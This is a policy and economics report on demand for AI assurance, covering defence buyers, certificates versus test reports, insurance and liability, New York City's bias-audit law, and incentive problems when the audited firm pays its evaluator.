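Some of the clearest accounts of actual buying come from the British security services, armed forces and police. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government representatives and industry providers between August and October 2025. The researchers worked through a security policy centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, with support from Imperial College London. The sample is small and includes suppliers, and these buyers have unusual concerns, such as secret data and the risk of deaths.

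What buyers purchased depended heavily on what they could do themselves. One intelligence organisation had built its own procedures for reviewing and auditing AI and used outside tools only for certain specialist tests. Parts of the armed forces lacked the staff to do this, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical". Others preferred in-house work because it avoided vetting a new company and drew on what one called "free resources". Some organisations assumed that any system they bought had already been through assurance. Low spending on outside evaluators can therefore mean that a buyer does not care about evidence, produces its own, or wrongly believes someone else has already produced it.

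### Questionnaires, SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Companies that buy software often apply their existing supplier checks to AI. The retailer might send the maker a security questionnaire, then ask for a SOC 2 report and perhaps an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. None of these addresses the retailer's question about wrongful refunds.

A security questionnaire is a list of questions from the buyer, such as whether the maker encrypts customer data, how quickly it reports a breach and which other companies handle the data. The maker answers them itself, so the result is a first-party declaration. The retailer could add questions about fraud tests, but it would need to know which ones to ask and how to recognise an evasive answer.

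SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accountancy firm examines a service company's controls, the rules and mechanisms that keep its systems and customers' data in order. Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company can also include availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with proper authority. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the design of the controls at one date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the tests and any exceptions.

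A SOC 2 report is therefore evidence, and a careful buyer can learn a good deal from the exceptions it lists. It might show that the maker removes former employees' access promptly and reviews changes to its code. But a fraudster can talk the agent into a refund without breaching any of those controls, because the agent already has the authority to pay. Even a report that covers processing integrity gives an opinion on the maker's controls, which the accountant can give without sending the agent any fraudulent messages.

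ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for how an organisation manages AI, requires a company to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance and correct what goes wrong. A certificate attests that the company's management system, within a stated scope, meets those requirements. The UK government says accredited certification of this kind verifies that a management system will deliver a consistent service. When the government published the roadmap in September 2025, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service was still running a pilot to accredit the bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

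The standard sets no limit on wrongful refunds. Each company chooses its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. One maker could cancel a launch after its agent paid six of 200 fraudsters, while another could record the same result, judge it tolerable and go ahead. Both could hold a valid certificate if each had followed a process that met the standard.

| What the retailer receives | Who produces it | What it covers | What it reveals about wrongful refunds |
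|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The maker | The maker's answers to the buyer's questions | Whatever the maker knows and chooses to tell |
| SOC 2 report | An accountancy firm that the maker hires | Controls over systems and data | Usually nothing directly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the maker hires | How the maker manages AI | That the maker has a process for managing such risks |
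| Test report on the agent | An evaluator | How one version behaved in particular tests | How many fraudulent requests the agent paid |

A certified process still has some value as evidence, because a maker that assigns responsibility for risks and investigates incidents is probably more likely to find a fault in its refund agent than one that does neither. But the retailer has to infer the agent's behaviour from the maker's practices, and the certificate does not measure how reliable that inference is. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, told Fathom that AI audits today do not clearly describe what the auditor is evaluating, which could be a company's governance or a system's bias. Participants in techUK's workshop saw progress towards certifying individual products, as distinct from accrediting the organisations that make them.

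### Does anyone pay for the evidence itself?

Sellers have commercial reasons to prefer a certificate. They can show the same one to every customer, and each customer's procurement department can tick a box. Members of the public also look for shortcuts. The 35 focus group participants in DSIT's study judged technology by familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks, and did not always want to understand the assurance behind them.

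In Fathom's *The Missing Layer*, Dave Garland, who manages the investment arm of the US National Association of Realtors, calls a paid-for badge marketing when the firm behind it has only approved a limited demonstration. When a vendor claims independent validation, he asks who did it and "under whose financial leverage". He also objects to vendors who treat the reputation of the underlying language model as proof that their own product works.

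However, Garland's complaint is about what sellers pay for, because the seller usually pays for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the buyer just asks to see it. His comments also describe only one investor's experience. Showing that buyers in general prefer certificates to evidence would require data on purchases, such as whether customers who receive a full test report behave differently from those who see only a certificate.

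There is firmer evidence that a certificate can stay in use without the checks it is supposed to represent. TRUSTe, an American company, sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards, and told the public that it rechecked those sites every year. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual check in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case. Visitors could not have told from the seal whether that year's check had happened. The same could happen with AI certificates if buyers never ask for the reports behind them.

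Weak methods can do similar damage even when an assessor carries out every step. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study in which 38 per cent of the AI governance tools reviewed mentioned, recommended or used problematic measurements that could lead to harm. DSIT adds that the UK has no system for checking whether assurance products can identify and reduce the harms they are meant to address.

Some deployers do seek evidence for their own use. Staff at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York measure the error rates of AI clinical tools, use language models to grade outputs and require a person to sign off. Its chief AI officer, Girish Nadkarni, told Fathom that hiring outside auditors for every use would be "unworkable", but that hiring them becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. A hospital has reason to care about the test results themselves, because a mistake would harm its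 patients even if the tool had a certificate.

British police forces bought an outside test to find out how accurate live facial recognition was and whether it made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. As Karner and colleagues describe, the police gave this work to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. The laboratory's 2023 study found that the software's fairness depended on the match threshold, the score above which it reports that a face belongs to someone on a watchlist. At lower thresholds it produced more false matches for Black people. A force can use that finding to choose a higher threshold, but a certificate for the supplier's management system would not have helped it make that choice.

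The largest set of examples comes from Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists the pairings. For instance, Changi General Hospital worked with SoftServe on a tool that summarises medical reports, and Standard Chartered worked with PwC on one that drafts emails to wealthy clients.

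Most of the deployers wanted to know about accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their use, and harmful content. They rarely relied on standard benchmarks, which are ready-made sets of test questions. Most used test data for their own application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases. The retailer, for example, would test the agent on the retailer's own returns policy and order records instead of accepting the language model's score on a general test.

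The pilot shows that deployers in banking, healthcare and other industries will take part in detailed tests run by outsiders. It is weaker evidence that they would have paid for those tests without help. A government body found and matched the participants, and one of its stated aims was to lay the foundations for a viable assurance market. The organisations had already deployed their applications, so the tests could not influence the original decision to deploy. The main findings are about how to test, and they do not include how many applications deployers changed, delayed or withdrew because of the results.

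Some participants also worried about cost. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval calls the cost and complexity of testing a headache, particularly for organisations without expertise in language models or large security budgets. The foundation has since continued the scheme as a "sandbox", and the latest group it presented in 2026 had 13 pairs of deployers and testers.

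Some buyers want more than a certificate. Hospitals, police forces and some banks have sought detailed results, usually where a failure would be serious for them. But it is hard to find public examples of an ordinary company that commissioned an outside test and then refused to buy. Such cases may be rare, or they may go unreported because neither the customer nor the seller has any reason to announce them.

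Evidence is more likely to affect a buyer's decision if the buyer decides in advance what would count as failure. One government interviewee described such an arrangement to Karner and colleagues. The government would set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers would test against them, and the government would then check the system itself or hire a third party to do so. The retailer's contract could similarly let it cancel the purchase if the agent paid more than two of 200 fraudulent requests. Six payouts would then be grounds for cancelling, whatever certificates the maker held.

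## Insurance, liability and law as sources of demand

A clause that lets the retailer cancel its contract doesn't help a shopper whose address the agent has already leaked. If the shopper can sue, the retailer and any company that insures it have to care about that loss too. Some researchers therefore expect insurers to become important customers for AI assurance. Governments can create demand more directly by requiring outside audits, as New York City has done for hiring software.

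### From a lawsuit to a test

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The retailer could face similar claims if its agent invented a returns policy, and much larger ones if it leaked bank details. The legal publication Lawfare argues that the prospect of judgments and settlements can push AI companies towards safer practices.

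The retailer can pay an insurer to take on this risk, and the insurer then has to estimate how likely a claim is. Suppose again that the refund agent has a 20 per cent chance of failing and that a failure would cost outsiders £900,000, but they can now recover all of it from the retailer. The insurer asks for the test described earlier, which catches 80 per cent of bad agents and wrongly fails 10 per cent of good ones.

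| What the insurer knows | Chance that the agent is bad | Average claim to expect |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | £180,000 |
| The agent passed | 5% | £47,000 |
| The agent failed | 67% | £600,000 |

Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a pass would cut the premium by about £133,000. After a fail, cover would cost more than the £500,000 the agent could earn, so the retailer would drop it. When outsiders bore the loss, the same retailer had no use for the test.

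Liability insurance can create demand for assurance only if third parties harmed by AI can sue. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft Californian policy report, wrote that insurance probably won't work without liability, because companies that never have to pay for a harm have no reason to insure against it. In Europe, the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which aimed to protect people harmed by AI as well as the law protects people harmed by other technologies. The European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Tech Policy Press).

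The insurer also has to reward a good test result with a lower premium. If it bases the premium only on the retailer's revenue, the retailer pays £180,000 whether or not the agent has passed a test, so ordering a test saves it nothing.

### Thin data and shared models

Insurers usually work out premiums from past claims, and AI agents have produced few. Suppose an insurer covers 50 similar agents for a year and receives no large claim. Even if each agent had a 5 per cent chance of causing one that year, the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 13. The insurer could wait for several more years of claims data, but by then the makers would have replaced the models.

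Past results can also mislead when conditions change. At a panel summarised for techUK (Buckley, 2026, *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation*), Sue Turner, who has been a non-executive director of an insurance company, gave the example of the American property firm Zillow. Its house-pricing algorithm worked in testing, then lost the company $300 million when conditions differed from those in its training data.

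Shared models create a different problem. An insurer might cover 100 retailers whose AI agents each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a £1 million claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay about £5 million and has only about a 1 per cent chance of paying more than £10 million. If all 100 agents run on the same language model and fail together, the expected payout is still £5 million, but the insurer has a 5 per cent chance of owing £100 million. It would have to hold far more capital and charge for it.

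Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that a small number of companies supply most of the underlying models, so one incident could affect customers in every industry. Turner added that insurers may not know how many of their customers depend on the same system. A test of the retailer's agent would not show this, so insurers would need a record of which model each policyholder uses and an evaluation of the model itself.

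### Exclusions and harms too large or small to claim for

A company's general liability policy may not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and they may have to pay for an AI failure they did not consider when they set the premium. A retailer with silent cover has little reason to order a test, since its insurer has not asked for one.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude liabilities tied to businesses' use of AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI.

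An exclusion could increase the demand for tests or have no effect on it. The retailer might buy separate AI cover from an insurer that examines the agent first, or it might go uninsured, in which case no insurer would require a test. The OECD article argues that insurers should keep offering cover and make it conditional on good risk management, including bias checks, adversarial tests and plans for handling incidents.

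Some possible losses are too large for this approach. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face. The largest technology companies can set up "captives", subsidiaries that insure their parent company, but a captive provides little independent oversight of its parent.

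Liability also gives a developer no financial reason to prevent further harm once damages would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The company could never pay compensation for that many deaths. The article proposes punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. If courts awarded them after smaller accidents, a developer might have to pay for a large risk while it still had the money.

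At the other extreme, an agent might wrongly refuse £5 refunds to 20,000 shoppers. Together they would lose £100,000, but few would sue over £5. Partnership on AI concludes that insurance will mainly address legal liability and does not suit every category of AI risk. An insurer has little reason to ask for a test of harms that rarely lead to claims, even if those harms are common.

### Guarantees and policies on sale

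An evaluator who reports that an agent paid six of 200 fraudsters will normally earn the same fee whatever the agent does next year. A guarantor promises to pay if the agent misses a stated level of performance, so it loses money when its prediction is wrong.

Suppose a guarantor charges the retailer £25,000 and will pay out £500,000 if the agent grants more than 5 per cent of fraudulent requests over the next year. Unless the guarantor is willing to lose money on the deal, it must think the chance of paying out is below 5 per cent. The retailer therefore gets a forecast from a party that will lose money if the forecast is wrong, which a test report does not provide.

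A guarantee can still be misleading because a guarantor may cover a bad agent if the premium is high enough, so the buyer needs to know the premium too. The retailer also has to prove the failure, which is difficult if it never discovers some of the fraudulent refunds. Buckley's panel discussed "parametric" insurance, which pays out when a measured quantity crosses an agreed threshold. This would require records of the system's behaviour that neither side could alter.

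The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold performance guarantees under the name aiSure since 2018. An AI provider promises its customers a level of performance, such as a maximum error rate, and Munich Re covers the provider's cost if the system falls short. Before agreeing, Munich Re's specialists examine how the provider built the model and use test data to estimate how often it will miss the target. The product suits tasks with a clear measure of error, but a guarantee would be harder to write for an agent whose worst failure is a rare leak of a customer's address.

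Armilla started in 2021 as a platform for evaluating AI and launched liability insurance in April 2025. It offers a warranty on the performance of AI software and a broader liability policy. Buckley reports that Armilla's underwriting relies on technical evaluations of the models and the setting where the customer uses them. Armilla can run these evaluations itself or accept ones the customer supplies. It has refused cover when a company's controls were immature and it could not confidently assess the risks of the intended use.

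AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, also combines testing with insurance. The results of the technical tests and audit described earlier can help an insurer decide whether to cover an agent and at what price. A retailer that sees an AIUC-1 certificate should ask separately whether the agent's maker has a policy, which failures it covers and how much it would pay.

A testing firm's incentive to be accurate also depends on who pays the claims. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back Armilla's liability policy, and Trout describes AIUC and Armilla as start-ups that both provide cover and help insurers to price AI risk. If another company pays the claims, the firm that ran the tests may lose business after a bad forecast, but it does not bear the full claim. It then has a stronger incentive to be accurate than an ordinary evaluator, but a weaker one than a guarantor using its own money.

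Buyers are starting to ask for this insurance. Dawson (2026) writes in *Covering AI* that large American companies now require some AI suppliers to insure against biased decisions, invented answers and copyright claims, often for more than 10 million per claim. Some of these contracts also require the customer's written approval before any AI system is updated, and allow the customer to inspect test records for two years after the contract ends. A customer that uses this right to inspect could see the evidence behind a certificate. Dawson works for Armilla and describes contracts it has seen, so his account does not show how common these terms are.

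### Can insurers make AI safer?

Trout is the most hopeful about insurers. He works for AIUC, but he finished the research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. The Institute for Law & AI published both his article and the sceptical one by Schwarcz and Wolff, and states that the sceptics' views are not necessarily its own.

Trout argues that insurers profit from reducing risk, since lower premiums attract customers and fewer accidents mean fewer claims. An insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood gains when one house becomes less likely to catch fire, because the neighbours' houses are safer too. The homeowner would not count that benefit. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could gain from safety research that each developer would prefer to leave to its rivals.

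Fire safety and workplace safety offer encouraging precedents. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout co-wrote, describes how insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study electrical fires, write standards and certify products. Trout also points to workplace accidents. After American states made employers liable for them in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices changed over the same period, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

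Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on cyber insurance, which resembles AI cover more closely. Companies often kept attacks secret, so insurers had little data on them. Insurers used long questionnaires that missed how a company had set up its defences, and based most premiums on revenue or industry. Improving its security therefore did little to lower a company's premium. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

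The two sides disagree most about whether insurers will look closely at what they insure. Trout notes that anyone can attack a live AI system cheaply to find its weaknesses, which is impossible with a nuclear reactor, and that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that customers and brokers press insurers to keep their checks light. An insurer that wants a month of tests could lose a customer to one that sends a two-page form. Lukasz Szpruch of the University of Edinburgh told Buckley's panel that many companies buying cyber insurance chose the less intrusive insurer.

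Trout also argues that even if insurers cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one, they can charge more to companies that deploy AI more widely, which would discourage excessive risk. That might improve safety, but it would create no demand for assurance, because a company could not lower its premium by passing a test.

Legal disputes can also discourage insurers from gathering evidence. Both articles describe cyber insurers whose lawyers limited what investigators recorded or shared after an attack, in case the information helped someone sue. An AI insurer might similarly spend money on defending claims rather than on testing. Trout and the sceptics both favour laws that force companies to disclose more. Trout would also make developers liable for certain catastrophes without requiring victims to prove negligence.

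For the largest risks, Trout proposes a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by the AI companies it covers. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to demand good safety practices from them. He cites nuclear power, where by the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in 20,000. Insurers can therefore sometimes price a risk with very little data, though reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do.

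Partnership on AI takes a position between the two. It expects insurance to increase the use of independent assurance eventually, but does not consider it "a ready-made lever" now. Insurers need reliable tests to price AI risk, and evaluators need more customers to develop better tests. The sceptics have the stronger evidence about how insurers behave when they compete for customers. Trout's case would be much stronger if AI insurers published data showing that agents with better test results had lower premiums and led to fewer claims.

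### New York City's Local Law 144

Legislators can require audits even if insurers don't. In 2021 New York City passed Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, New York City law bars an employer from using an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent, but the employer hires it. The law covers tools that score, rank or classify people, and it applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions.

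The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

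American federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although the figure might lead to a lawsuit under other laws. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known study of the law. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

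The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that the law did not apply because a person had the final say. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether there should have been one. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

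Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published impact ratio could help the plaintiff win it. Here liability discouraged employers from sharing evidence, while supporters of insurance hope it will do the opposite.

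The published results fit that explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, while auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. The missing reports might have shown worse results, but the study could not prove it.

Federal policy has since changed employers' incentives. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the part of civil rights law that covers practices with unequal effects. Burrows formerly chaired the federal agency that enforces it. Weaker enforcement gives employers less reason to hide a bad ratio, but also less reason to check for one.

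Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditors. Three firms accounted for more than half of the reports. In this larger collection, 53 per cent of audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers did not suppress every unfavourable result.

The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real applications. Some of this data consisted of randomly generated scores for imaginary applicants, which don't measure how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

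In 83 per cent of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known applicants from a group, and *x* applicants have unknown backgrounds, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the published ratio for women is 0.9. If another 40 applicants did not state their sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 45 in 140 to 85 in 140, and the ratio from 0.64 to 1.21. By this method, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The method assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

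In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's complaints line never reached DCWP. The comptroller also found at least 17 potential problems among 32 companies that DCWP had already reviewed, where DCWP had found only one.

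DCWP blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and provide more technical help with reviewing audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the three firms that produce most of the audits.

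DCWP may enforce the law more actively. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget and more staff, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. DCWP has also proposed a rule on AI chatbots, which could affect retailers with customers in the city. A separate law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), requires a study of how these hiring tools affect employees.

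### Audit duties in other places

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but lets its maker check for itself that the software meets the requirements. The Act requires an outside check for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. Only a "notified body", an organisation designated by a national authority, may carry out this check, so the Act in effect licenses these assessors. The retailer's refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

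The Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The commitment to use outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code of practice, which allows exceptions and does not license the evaluators. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, goes further. Since 2024 it has required annual independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes.

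California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large AI developers to report on their models' risks and safeguards. It does not require an outside audit, so the state does not need to license auditors. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits and relied more on liability, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer SB 53's approach because reports on risks and incidents could give insurers and regulators the data they lack.

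California's Senate Bill 813 proposed rewarding developers with exemption from some lawsuits if an independent panel had reviewed and approved their models. According to Wahl, Partnership on AI is concerned that this could shift too much risk to the public while evaluation methods are still immature. A mistaken approval would let a dangerous model through and also take away its victims' right to compensation.

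The US Congress is considering bills on frontier AI, but none has become law, and no federal statute yet sets qualifications for people who evaluate advanced models. Some states are choosing lighter duties. Illinois has drafted rules that would require employers to give notice of their use of AI and keep records for four years, but may not require formal bias audits, according to Nelson Mullins (2026).

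Governments can also set conditions as buyers. US federal agencies must ensure that their contracts let them test AI used in high-stakes work. They must also test high-impact systems under realistic conditions before using them, assess their effects and monitor them afterwards. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading American law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding any "test or review" of an AI product, but had the clause removed at the last minute.

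These procurement rules create demand for evaluation, but not necessarily for outside evaluators. An agency's own staff can do the tests, and the independent reviewer of its impact assessment works within the agency. But a supplier that wants government contracts has to allow tests that a private customer might not ask for. Resaro describes a recommendation by the Partnership on AI to make assurance a condition of government purchases and funding.

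### What a mandate buys

Local Law 144 created work for auditors, but it gave employers little reason to pay for a good audit. An auditor who only calculates the required ratios satisfies the law and can charge less than one who also investigates why the tool rejects certain people.

The required calculations are simple enough to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to do this by adapting its broader method to the law's minimum requirements. They also used the experience to point out problems with the law's measures and data. Automation lowers the cost of complying, but it does not help with issues the law does not cover.

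The rules also leave the auditor important choices, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) lists as how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could investigate thoroughly, or do as little as possible for a lower fee. Szpruch expects AI assurance in general to become a box-ticking exercise, with providers competing on price, unless there are rigorous standards for auditing systems.

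A hiring tool can also pass the required audit and still discriminate by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Local Law 144 allows auditors to combine data from different jobs, which can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants for office jobs, and the reverse for warehouse jobs. Each group has 90 selections from 200 applications, so the combined impact ratio is 1.0, even though the ratio for each job is 0.5.

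Cheap audits still have some value. Without the law, Gerchick and colleagues would have had few results to compare. They found many ratios low enough to deserve a closer look. They recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place and keep the old versions. They also recommend that each audit identify the version of the tool and examine more groups of people. Researchers could then compare tools and follow them over time, and employers would find it harder to replace an embarrassing report unnoticed.

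Licensing might keep out auditors who rely on random numbers, but it would raise costs and could leave even fewer firms to choose from. It would not change which tests are required or who hires the auditor. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm the next year.

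## How the source of payment affects an evaluator's report

New York's bias auditors work for the employers whose software they check. Brundage and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the audited organisation chooses and pays its auditor, "auditee pays". Company auditors, credit rating agencies and the firms behind most certificates work on the same terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

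### What an examiner has to lose

Suppose the maker of the refund agent pays an evaluator £40,000 for this year's report and would normally rehire it for the next four years. A harsh report could cost the evaluator £160,000 in future fees. Even without a threat from the maker, the evaluator might blame a payout to a fraudster on a fault in the test, or describe a serious weakness in mild language. If makers drop strict evaluators and keep lenient ones, the lenient ones will end up with most of the work.

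Defenders of the arrangement reply that evaluators depend on their reputations, because once buyers learn that an evaluator passes bad agents, its reports lose their value to makers too. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite an analyst's 2007 account in which the rating agency Standard & Poor's claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues".

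Whether that is true depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose exposure would cost the evaluator £1 million of other business. Going easy on the maker then pays only if the chance of exposure is below

£160,000 ÷ £1,000,000 = 16%.

Reputation works only if errors come to light and relying parties notice them. Becker and Milbourn point out that feedback on ratings is slow and imprecise, because few companies default and a default may come years after the rating. Feedback could be even worse for a refund agent, because the retailer may miss many fraudulent refunds. Even if the retailer finds them, the maker may have updated the agent since the test, and the evaluator can reply that the version it examined was sound.

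Makers also form opinions of evaluators and may value different qualities. Duflo and colleagues note that an audit firm can gain clients by building a reputation for leniency. They also cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two sets of ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

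### Bare certificates and the kindest rating

An evaluator can serve buyers badly by publishing very little, even if it softens none of its results. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that has no competitors and decides what to reveal. In a range of cases, the certifier makes the most money by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

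The five refund agents are worth £100,000 to £500,000, and this example ignores what they cost to supply. Suppose the certifier sets a standard so low that all five pass, and the retailer assumes that any agent without a certificate is the worst one. A certified agent then sells for £300,000, the average of the five, while an uncertified one would sell for £100,000. Each maker will therefore pay up to £200,000 for a certificate. The certifier can collect nearly £1 million, although its certificates do not help the retailer tell the agents apart.

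If the certifier published each agent's exact value instead, it could earn at most about £450,000, by charging the makers of the three best agents £150,000 each. The other two makers would not pay for certification, and the retailer would pay £150,000 for either of their agents, which is the average value of the two.

The bare certificate is a bad deal for the maker of the best agent, who pays £200,000 for it and then sells an agent worth £500,000 for £300,000. A second certifier could win this maker's business by offering a full report for £50,000. Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A follow-up paper, *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, also considers how sellers choose the quality of their products. A certifier gives them a reason to improve quality, but they improve it less than they would if buyers had full information.

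Real certifiers often reveal as little as Lizzeri's theory suggests. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers issuing pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected running cost. Profit may not be the only reason certifiers reveal so little, since shoppers can read a pass/fail label more quickly than a table of results.

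Having several evaluators creates a different problem if the seller can choose which report to publish. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp analysed this "ratings shopping" in 2009 and explained it in an article for CEPR, a network of economists. Suppose the refund agent pays 3 per cent of fraudulent requests, and three honest evaluators test it by different methods. Each is equally likely to report 1, 3 or 5 per cent, so their reports are right on average. If the seller commissions all three and publishes only the lowest figure, the published figure will average about 1.7 per cent.

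The maker gains much less from shopping when a product is easy to assess. If the three evaluators could report only 2.9, 3 or 3.1 per cent, the lowest figure would hardly differ from the truth. The maker would do better to publish all three, because buyers pay more when they are less uncertain. Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain why inflated ratings became a serious problem only when banks began selling very complex mortgage investments, although sellers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. AI agents probably belong with the complex products. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that results are hard to compare across firms if every firm invents its own tests.

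Shopping for reports affects prices only if buyers do not know about it. If the retailer knew that the maker had commissioned three reports, it could ask for the other two or trust the published one less. A public register of every test that makers commission would therefore help. But it would not stop an evaluator from softening its report to please a client, and Skreta and Veldkamp warn that fixing only one of these problems is unlikely to be enough.

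### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

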